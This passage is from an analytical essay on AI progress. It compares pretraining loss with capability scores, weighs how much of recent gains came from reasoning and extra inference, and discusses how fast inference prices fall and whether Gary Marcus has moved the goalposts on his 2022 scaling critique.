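The matching losses suggest that OpenAI built o1, and perhaps o3, on a base model much like GPT-4o's. If so, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment that held pretraining fixed and changed what came after. It doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of more inference, because o1 and o3 also write out much longer reasoning than GPT-4o. Neither change could have shown up in the loss, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect RL and, as Pachocki notes, a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

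The widest gap is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which had about the same loss but ECI scores of 126.2 and 153.3. GPT-4 scored 1% on Epoch AI's competition-style mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME without tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The announcement also reports results on GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. The experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good or better 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. OpenAI chose to report the AIME and GDPval and ran GPT-5.2 with heavy or maximum reasoning effort, so the results show the model at its best.

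### Different companies sped up at different times

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. To test whether the trend had changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compared how well each predicted later data. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best.

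Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label here. Within the same few months, developers used more inference compute, did more RL and had models write out their reasoning, so the timing of the break doesn't show how much each contributed. The timing is evidence against pretraining as the cause at OpenAI, because the company's models improved faster while their pretraining loss stayed flat.

The frontier line joins the record-setting models of different companies. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) splits the line by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and soon dominated the frontier, so the frontier seemed to speed up too. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025.

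Epoch AI's scores bear this out fairly well. These are Anthropic's rates between four of its models:

| Period | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 119.5 to 130.0 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 130.0 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

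Most scores have a margin of error of a few points, so the last rate, which covers less than nine months, is the least certain. But there is no sign of a doubling in 2024.

Many people credit Anthropic's later speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers develop AI. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be large-scale RL for reasoning, as it was at OpenAI a year earlier. If each company gets one doubling when it adopts this kind of RL, the frontier will speed up only once, however many companies adopt it. If agents are speeding up research, further doublings could follow. Capability scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same jump.

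### In 2026 the loss moved first

At OpenAI, early 2026 looks like the reverse of 2024. Pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster, yet the ECI of the company's standard models rose by only about 13 points a year, from 153.3 (GPT-5.2, December 2025) to 161.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026). This was roughly the frontier's rate since 2024.

METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures prediction one token at a time, whereas many benchmark scores depend on answers that follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. A new base model might predict each token much better but sustain a long argument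 only slightly better, so its scores would improve less than its loss suggests. The reverse would apply to o1 and o3, which predicted single tokens no better than GPT-4o but made far better use of long outputs. The hypothesis is sensible but has not yet been confirmed.

Delay is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Most of the fall in loss below GPT-4.5's level came with models that OpenAI finished after the spring. In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and it soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Extending the 14-point trend from Claude Fable 5's June score gives only about 168. METR's researchers still see no break in the ECI, and two high scores are weak evidence of a new trend. But those scores make it risky to conclude that OpenAI's lower loss brought little benefit.

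### How much to trust OpenAI's curve

Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and one possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If it needed 5% fewer for OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and the apparent standstill between the two models would have been a fall of about 0.05. The switch could therefore explain the part of the flat stretch before May 2024, but not why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had the same loss. A tokenizer change could explain the 2026 drop only if OpenAI had switched again.

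The small test set makes the exact values less reliable, but the text was the same for every model, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect all of them. The set's size alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from about 0.9 to 0.73 across several successive models.

A more serious worry is that the newer models may have trained on text that looks more like the test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose not to compare their own models by loss on a fixed set because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's curve is that kind of comparison. Raschka cites choosing how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its models would have improved more at predicting code than at predicting history or law.

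*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-agent company Magic, compares Magic's training recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model. It reports loss in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text and so removes the effect of the tokenizer. To match DeepSeek's loss, Magic's recipe needed 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. The measured improvement therefore varied almost threefold with the choice of text, even with the same two recipes and the tokenizer's effect removed.

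Anthropic's data are some evidence that OpenAI's result isn't an artefact of its test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's November internal model also had a sharply lower loss, and its AECI score jumped at the same time. Anthropic used different text and a different tokenizer, so a quirk in OpenAI's test couldn't have caused this, but it is only one model. OpenAI's pretraining probably did improve much faster in 2026, although the "seven times faster" figure is for one company's code and may not hold for text in general.

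### More compute, better data or better recipes

OpenAI's chart doesn't have compute on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't show how the company lowered the loss. Suppose GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as Gwern thought possible when people still called it Orion. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. If GPT-4 used 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the earlier fall of 0.08 works out to 0.04 for each tenfold increase, and GPT-4.5 nearly matched that rate. If GPT-4 used only ten times as much, the return on compute more than halved. The published losses fit both the first case, which is a modest step with a normal result, and the second, which looks a lot like an axis wall.

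In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for 2026 based largely on compute. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, its president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was long enough for a larger training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and then used the compute that had accumulated meanwhile. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

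A company that fell behind the trend in frontier training compute and then rejoined it could in principle have achieved the whole fall in loss with compute alone. With the 2020 scaling law's exponent of 0.05 and an unchanged recipe, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.732 would take nearly 80 times GPT-4's compute. Frontier training compute has been growing more than fourfold a year, which compounds to at least 160-fold between March 2023 and November 2026. This is a very rough estimate, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and a different kind of text, and the law doesn't include a minimum loss.

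Anthropic probably relied on better data, better algorithms and RL instead, since most of its 2026 releases stayed below 10^26 FLOPs. McCandlish's statement covers only "most" released models, so it doesn't show how much compute went into the internal model with the sharply lower loss.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms. (This is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, not the Patel who co-wrote *Scaling Laws*.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and an openly published model recipe that used that year's ideas about network design and training. They then paired recipes and data from different years, such as an old recipe with new data, and trained models at several levels of compute. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

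A developer who kept the 2019 text would have needed 12.0 times as much compute to score as well as with the 2025 text. Better models were worth 3.7 times the compute. If the gains from data and models multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but the experiment's largest budget was 10^19 FLOPs, ten million times less than the 10^26 at the frontier. Some algorithms help only in large models, so the experiment would understate their value. Multiple-choice quizzes may also overstate the benefit of better data, since curators often select text that resembles a textbook. And the public recipes stop in 2025, before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply. The result makes it quite plausible that better text accounted for much of the improvement in 2026, but cannot show that it did.

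Magic's figures come from larger runs and from 2026. The company says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model for about $0.5 million, then spent about $4 million on a run that beat every public base model on its perplexity tests. It estimates that a model that good would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. Magic has an obvious interest in such numbers, and it doesn't divide the gain between data and algorithms. But its charts have FLOPs on the horizontal axis, and they suggest that a developer in 2026 could lower its loss a great deal without a giant training run. OpenAI's steep curve by itself is therefore poor evidence that brute scaling has become worthwhile again.

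OpenAI's next few models should help show whether the faster fall in loss in 2026 was catching up or a lasting acceleration. From GPT-4 to the internal model of November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI was mostly working through a backlog, the rate should drop from 0.156 in 2026 to roughly that average once the backlog is gone. Pachocki, however, thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through the end of 2027, two years of delayed research will no longer be enough to explain it.

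## Whether gains bought with expensive inference count as progress

OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 18 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly because it writes much longer reasoning before it answers. Users pay for that reasoning with every question. Someone could therefore accept every benchmark score since 2024 and still object that developers have mostly found a way to spend more on each answer.

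People who argue about this often confuse three quantities:

- The best result at any price is the highest score that any system reaches, however much it spends on each task.
- The best result at a fixed price is the highest score within a stated budget, such as $10 a task.
- The price of a fixed result is the least that a user has to spend to reach a stated score.

This invented example shows how they can come apart.

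| Best score with a budget of | $1 a task | $10 a task | $100 a task | $1,000 a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Year 2, if models learn to use longer reasoning | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Year 2, if models only get cheaper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Longer reasoning raises the highest achievable score, regardless of price, from 50% to 70%, but a user who can spend only $10 sees no improvement. Cheaper models reduce the price of a 50% score from $10 to $1 without raising the highest achievable score.

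Some of these quantities can't always be measured. In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) explains that the best result at any price has no definite value if scores never stop rising with spending, and that if a model can't reach a score, that score has no finite price for it. In practice, testers limit spending. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for instance, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

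Something close to the longer-reasoning case has already happened on one benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on models sold between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the record kept rising while the best score under a fixed price limit levelled off. Among models that offered the best score for their price, holding price constant roughly halved the rate of improvement. Price mattered much less for coding and competition mathematics. The GPQA estimate depends on which models are included, since holding price constant didn't change the trend among the seven record-setters alone.

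### Paying again for every answer

On OpenAI's o1 charts, raising accuracy on the AIME from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over billions of answers, but every answer needs its own inference. If the price of an answer goes from one cent to one dollar, a million answers cost $1 million instead of $10,000. IMD, a business school, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month.

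Using 100 times as much inference compute may be no better than brute force. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, and software could recognise a correct answer, going from 20% to 80% would take only about seven times as many attempts. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, so brute force would need more attempts than that. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord guesses that o1 did beat brute force, but says that OpenAI's charts provide little evidence of it.

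*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic built the newer model from the older one. Ord plotted scores against answer length and drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's results at different lengths. The gain from RL with no extra inference is the height of this line above 3.6 Sonnet's score at the same answer length. Any further rise along the line comes from longer answers.

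| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. If the two models cost the same per token, a user with a fixed budget would have got 6 of the 34 points.

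Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that longer answers accounted for about half the gain, by testing the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. But Ord notes that even then it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their figure for RL includes some of the gain from extra inference. Ord's figures cover only one pair of models from one company. The straight line also can't be right close to 0%, although Ord still attributed most of the gain to longer answers when using an S-curve.

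RL may still have mattered a lot despite these shares, because without it the older model could not have gained as much from longer answers. Ord's figures are therefore better evidence of who has to pay for the improvement than of what caused it.

### The hourly cost of AI agents

Two months later, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were completing longer tasks partly by spending more on them. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's METR time horizon by the time the task takes a human. By this measure, an agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour.

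METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. For each model, Ord found a sweet spot, where an hour's worth of human work costs the least, and a saturation point, beyond which 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. At their sweet spots, the models' costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at its saturation point, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, on tasks it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend was turning into "the Formula 1 of AI performance", which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

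The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are shaky, as Ord acknowledges, because METR seems to have estimated their prices from o1's. The method probably also overstates hourly costs. METR's chart shows a spending limit per task, and a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon. Suppose an agent usually spends $2 on a two-hour task, but needs a limit of $20 to finish the occasional six-hour task that lifts its horizon to two hours. Dividing the $20 limit by two hours gives $10 an hour, although the agent usually spends $1 an hour on two-hour tasks.

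Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes a better test, which is whether AI's cost is rising as a share of the human cost. Suppose an agent spends $12 on a one-hour task that costs $120 in wages. If next year's agent spends $96 on an eight-hour task, it spends eight times as much but still costs 10% of what a person would. A developer could repeat that kind of progress many times without AI becoming uneconomic. If the agent spent $480 instead, its share would be 50%, and another such increase would make it more expensive than a person. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, but illustrated the argument with made-up data.

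METR has since tried to compare the two costs directly. In July, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which AI and human effort achieve the same progress. According to The Decoder, METR tested six models on a speedrun, a contest to cut a program's running time, starting from a record that people had already optimised heavily. Each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour, though this estimate is very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, even though each could spend up to $10,000. So on this unusually hard task, the best model matched human labour on cost only up to a speedup of about 1.3%, beyond which people were better value.

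The cost of inference should be compared with the cost of human labour when a person would otherwise do the job. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* put the cost of paying a human to solve one ARC-AGI puzzle at about $5, while an early version of o3 cost $27 in its cheaper setting. An employer had no reason to use o3 at that price, but a fivefold gap closes soon if prices are falling quickly.

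### How fast prices fall

The main objection in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is that Ord compared only models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out how much cheaper the same results became afterwards. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025, and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

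Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate good solutions that were expensive for a large model to produce. But Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fall may be slower than measured. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested whether AI agents could turn their own abilities into cheap tools for use at scale, and most fell short, not just because they ran out of their budget of 5 million tokens.

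Gundlach and colleagues found a similar range, with prices falling 5.3-fold a year for a given GPQA Diamond score and 11.7-fold for a given score in competition mathematics. Their data on coding were too thin to establish that prices fell. The cost of running the record-setting model, however, rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Better algorithms lowered the price of a given score about threefold a year and cheaper hardware about 1.3-fold, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the figure for algorithms comes from just two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period.

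Data from 2026 show prices falling faster by some measures and not at all by others. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, using measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that a level of capability that cost $1.22 per task in February cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop. Yet *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the average posted price per token of benchmarked models rose by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Buyers got more for their money only because companies kept selling better models at similar prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, likewise found no clear fall in flagship prices, though the prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years.

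Posted prices have since fallen too. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which score better than their predecessors and cost half as much or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). In November Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

Even when each further gain costs much more than the last, the total cost can be small. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests models on 150 questions about analog circuits. Answering all of them cost under $3 for a score of about 88% and about $8 for 95%, and the last 3.5 points cost another $20. That final step was by far the worst value, but even the top score cost less than 20 cents a question. A fully correct answer to a given question has become more expensive, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. But a user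 who needs only a given overall score can get it for much less than before by choosing a smaller model.

### When one success is enough

Mathematicians need to find a proof only once, and anyone can then read it for free, so even a very expensive proof can be worth the money. An expensive attack can also be worth the money, because an attacker who wants a company's files needs to get in only once.

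*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of larger inference budgets at the UK's AI Security Institute, included hacking exercises. All ten models that took the exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. At GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 50 million tokens would cost between $100 and $500. A bank would have to take an attack seriously even if it cost 100 times as much as an ordinary chatbot conversation.

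### What a tight budget hides

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual on most of the benchmarks, replaced older parts of long attempts with summaries so the models could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they told the model whether each answer was right.

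| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

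Testing at the usual budget can therefore greatly understate a model's ability, but only on some tests. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used just 12 of its problems. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even when it had no way to identify the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points for models that were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points for those that were not.

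Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of their successors kept improving as the budget grew. The newer models mostly solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens on problems within their reach on only four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed this way.

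This can lead people to understate or overstate progress when they compare models across years. Suppose last year's model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 10 million, while this year's scores 40% and 60% with the same budgets. Testing both models only at 1 million tokens shows a 10-point gain and misses the 25-point gain at 10 million. If testers instead compare last year's score at 1 million with this year's at 10 million, they find a 30-point gain, part of which comes from the larger budget. Testers have raised the usual FrontierMath budget from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, so old and new scores may not be comparable.

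Even model rankings can change with the token budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens and found that rankings reversed on all three benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models at the same wide range of budgets. But token prices differ between models. A million output tokens cost $10 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 with GPT-6 Luna, so finding the best result at a fixed price requires comparing models at equal cost.

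### A score that costs 100 times the usual budget

Suppose $5 is the usual budget for a task, and today's record score costs $500. If the price of that score falls tenfold a year, it will cost $50 next year and $5 the year after. In general, a score that costs k times the usual budget becomes affordable after log k / log d years, where d is the factor by which its price falls each year.

| Yearly fall in price | Years until a score at 100 times the usual budget becomes affordable |
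|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.49-fold | 11.5 |

The slowest rate is the yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It is roughly the rate that would remain if models and algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper. So it matters why prices are falling. If researchers could no longer raise the record but kept making models more efficient, users on a $5 budget would see two more years of progress after the frontier stalled, whereas reaching the same score would take them more than a decade if model development stopped altogether.

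If each new record costs more than the last, ordinary users also fall further behind. Suppose this year's record costs 100 times the usual budget, next year's costs 1,000 times, and prices fall tenfold a year. The first then becomes affordable in two years and the second in four. Users with ordinary budgets still benefit from expensive inference, but they get a year's worth of frontier progress every two years, half the speed that the records suggest.

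### A billion-dollar solver and a cheaper model

Suppose a system could solve any problem for a billion dollars. The best result available at any price would be as good as possible, but someone with $10 to spend on a problem would get no better result than before. It would still be odd to call this a plateau, because governments would pay a billion dollars for a vaccine against a new pandemic, and everyone could use the answer afterwards. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would reach $10 in eight years. It might get there sooner if the owner spent the first billion dollars asking the system for a cheaper version of itself.

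With real systems, spending more on inference raises the chance of getting an answer but doesn't guarantee one. If a model beats the record by a few points only when run at 100 times the cost, and nobody would pay that much for its answers, the record is weak evidence against a plateau. The evidence is much stronger if the price later falls or some buyers have problems worth the cost.

If a model gave exactly the same answers as today's best at a thousandth of the price, overall capability could still be at a plateau, because the best systems couldn't do anything new. But the lower price could change people's work more than a new record would. CatalystNeuro wanted to check about 10,000 scientific papers for reuse of shared datasets. In March 2026 that would have cost several thousand dollars with a capable enough model, and by August it cost a little over $100. The price drop made it practical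 to read all the papers instead of a sample.

A much lower price can also improve the best result a user can get on a fixed budget. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance and 100 attempts give it more than 99%. If software can recognise the correct answer, a user who can now afford 100 attempts instead of ten can solve a problem that was usually out of reach, even though the model is unchanged. The extra attempts are worth much less if nobody can tell which answer is correct.

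## Who has been accused of moving the goalposts, and on what grounds

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure after seeing the result, without saying so. A critic would be doing this if they predicted that AI would stop improving, saw scores rise while the best answers cost 100 times as much, and then said the prediction was really about what $10 can buy. A supporter of scaling could do the same by promising gains from larger models and later pointing to gains from longer reasoning.

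An honest, open correction can look like moving the goalposts because it also changes the test, but it leaves the old claim on record as a mistake. People whose critics remember only a headline may honestly repeat what they originally wrote, and that can sound like a retreat. To tell these cases apart from moved goalposts, it helps to check what the original words ruled out, whether the speaker announced the change, and whether the new version still rules anything out. Someone whose new version rules out nothing may be sincere, but a claim that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

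### What Marcus wrote in 2022

Gary Marcus has probably been accused of moving the goalposts more than any other sceptic. He replies that people misremember *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* or never read it. The Nautilus article made claims on several subjects, some much riskier than others.

| Subject | What the essay claimed | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | They are observations and might not hold forever | Very little, since "might" allows for either outcome |
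| Timing | The field may already be near its scaling limits, and "perhaps" near diminishing returns | Large gains from scaling soon afterwards, though the essay gave no date or amount |
| Reliability | Making models like GPT-3 bigger makes them more fluent but no more trustworthy | A larger model of the same kind that makes clearly fewer false statements |
| Symbolic methods | Hybrids seem the best way forward, and no single approach will ever be enough | A general AI built from deep learning alone |

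Critics who quote the title as a failed forecast about all of AI have misread the essay. In it, Marcus wrote that he felt some optimism about the field for the first time in 40 years, because interest in hybrids was growing. But the title is unqualified, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that GPT-4, a significant advance on GPT-3, came out only a year later.

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained instead that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that no future GPT would ever solve. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but still thought the approach lacked real comprehension. He offered a bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned it down because he also expected them to succeed,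 so the bet couldn't have shown whether he or Marcus understood language models better.

### How Marcus later described the essay

After the November 2024 reports about Orion, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns and that the essay had been right. He now described its central argument as the claim that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or abstraction. He also said he had first seen direct empirical evidence of diminishing returns in April 2024. That is in tension with the essay, which had suggested two years earlier that the limits might already have arrived.

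Marcus gave the most candid account in February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. A key claim was that adding data and compute to existing language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He admitted that he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps would come, and that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. He then called the single large leap since 2022 "broadly consistent" with the essay's warnings. It was, but no leaps or two leaps would also have been consistent with them.

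Later that month, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, reprinted two paragraphs of the essay as its central passage. The quotation stops just before the sentence suggesting that we may already be running into scaling limits. Marcus may have thought the timing was a side issue, or that events had confirmed it by then. But GPT-4 was stronger evidence against that sentence than against any other in the essay, and readers could not tell from the reprint that it had been left out.

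By May 2026, Marcus (2026) was describing the essay as "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits". He said it had argued only that scaling pure language models would not reach AGI and that the field would need symbolic tools, and he called its substance "100% correct". Yet he had earlier claimed to have coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, when the interviewer for Communications of the ACM mentioned diminishing returns from language models. He thus presented the essay partly as a warning about diminishing returns when pretraining looked weak, but left that part out once models had become much stronger.

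In Marcus's defence, he was making the claim about AGI before 2026. The essay argues that building AGI from deep learning alone would be foolhardy. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, from December 2025, he again named his target as the idea that scaling alone would produce general intelligence, and he had made the same point in February. He has mostly kept the goalposts in place on AGI and symbols, but he has never clearly said that the essay's suggestion came too early.

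### Does a harness count as scaling?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a language model inside a harness that lets it read files, run programs and check the results. After its source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that it "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with rule-based software. His main evidence was a 3,167-line file, much of it one big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and concluded that Claude Code was not a victory for pure language models.

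Critics reply that "pure scaling" is now defined so narrowly that Marcus's claim about it can't be proved wrong. They had understood him to be saying that language models were the wrong approach, but he now seems to be saying that a language model needs to be able to run some code. If ordinary software around a model makes it neurosymbolic, nearly every AI product qualifies. One commenter on Marcus's article recalled that GPT-3 had been surrounded by simple text-matching filters, which by that standard would make the essay's main example of deep learning's failures a hybrid. Marcus has since applied the neurosymbolic label to a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. According to ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he credited much of its gain to symbolic tools, though he also made a numerical prediction about its limits, which is easier to check.

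Marcus says he always meant this, and the 2022 text largely supports him. It listed AlphaGo as a hybrid because the program combined neural networks with tree search, a symbolic method from the 1950s. It also said that nearly all software works by manipulating symbols. Claude Code fits that description. When someone asked Marcus why he treated the use of harnesses as a failure, he answered that he didn't, because he had been arguing for it.

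He has stretched the term elsewhere, though. In February 2025 he counted DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as support for neurosymbolic AI because its training used a "rule-based reward system" to check some answers. But in the 2022 essay he credited deep learning with mastering the video games Pong and Breakout, and mentioned symbolic help only for Go and chess. The programs that mastered Pong and Breakout learned from the game's score, which is also computed by fixed rules, so in 2022 he did not treat a rule-based reward as enough to make a system a hybrid. If it is enough now, almost all RL training on mathematics and code counts as symbolic AI, including the training behind most of the gains that Marcus's opponents would call scaling.

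The size of the harness doesn't show how much it contributed. To find out, someone would have to run an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. Suppose the scores came out like this:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

In this invented case, the new harness adds 10 points to the old model and 25 to the new one, while the new model adds 30 points in the old harness and 45 in the new. Marcus could truthfully say that symbolic code raised the score from 50% to 75%, and a supporter of scaling that a better model raised it from 30% to 75%. Both matter, but the model matters more. Marcus's article includes no such comparison for Claude Code. GPT-5.2's perfect score on the AIME without tools shows that at least some large gains did not need a harness when the model was answering.

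Letting a model work longer inside the same harness is scaling, because it uses more inference compute. Writing a better harness is not scaling in any useful sense, because nobody has found a law that relates lines of code to capability. Under this distinction, a better harness around an unchanged model supports Marcus, and a better model in an unchanged harness supports the other side, provided that more compute made the model better.

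In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from deep learning without a paradigm shift centred on the sort of neurosymbolic systems Marcus talks about. He gave 40% to a stricter version that allowed no further paradigm shifts, only minimal additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text. Those forecasts ruled out much more than Marcus's essay did. But if AGI is a large language model in an elaborate harness, both men could claim to have been right.

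### Who promised gains from pretraining alone?

Marcus says that investors put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and more chips would be enough for AGI. The clearest statement of that idea in his Fortune article is from Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that it was all about scale now, though he also wanted models to be safer and more efficient. Marcus also quotes Elon Musk's 2024 projection that AI would outsmart any one human around the end of 2025, but the quoted words do not tie it to pretraining.

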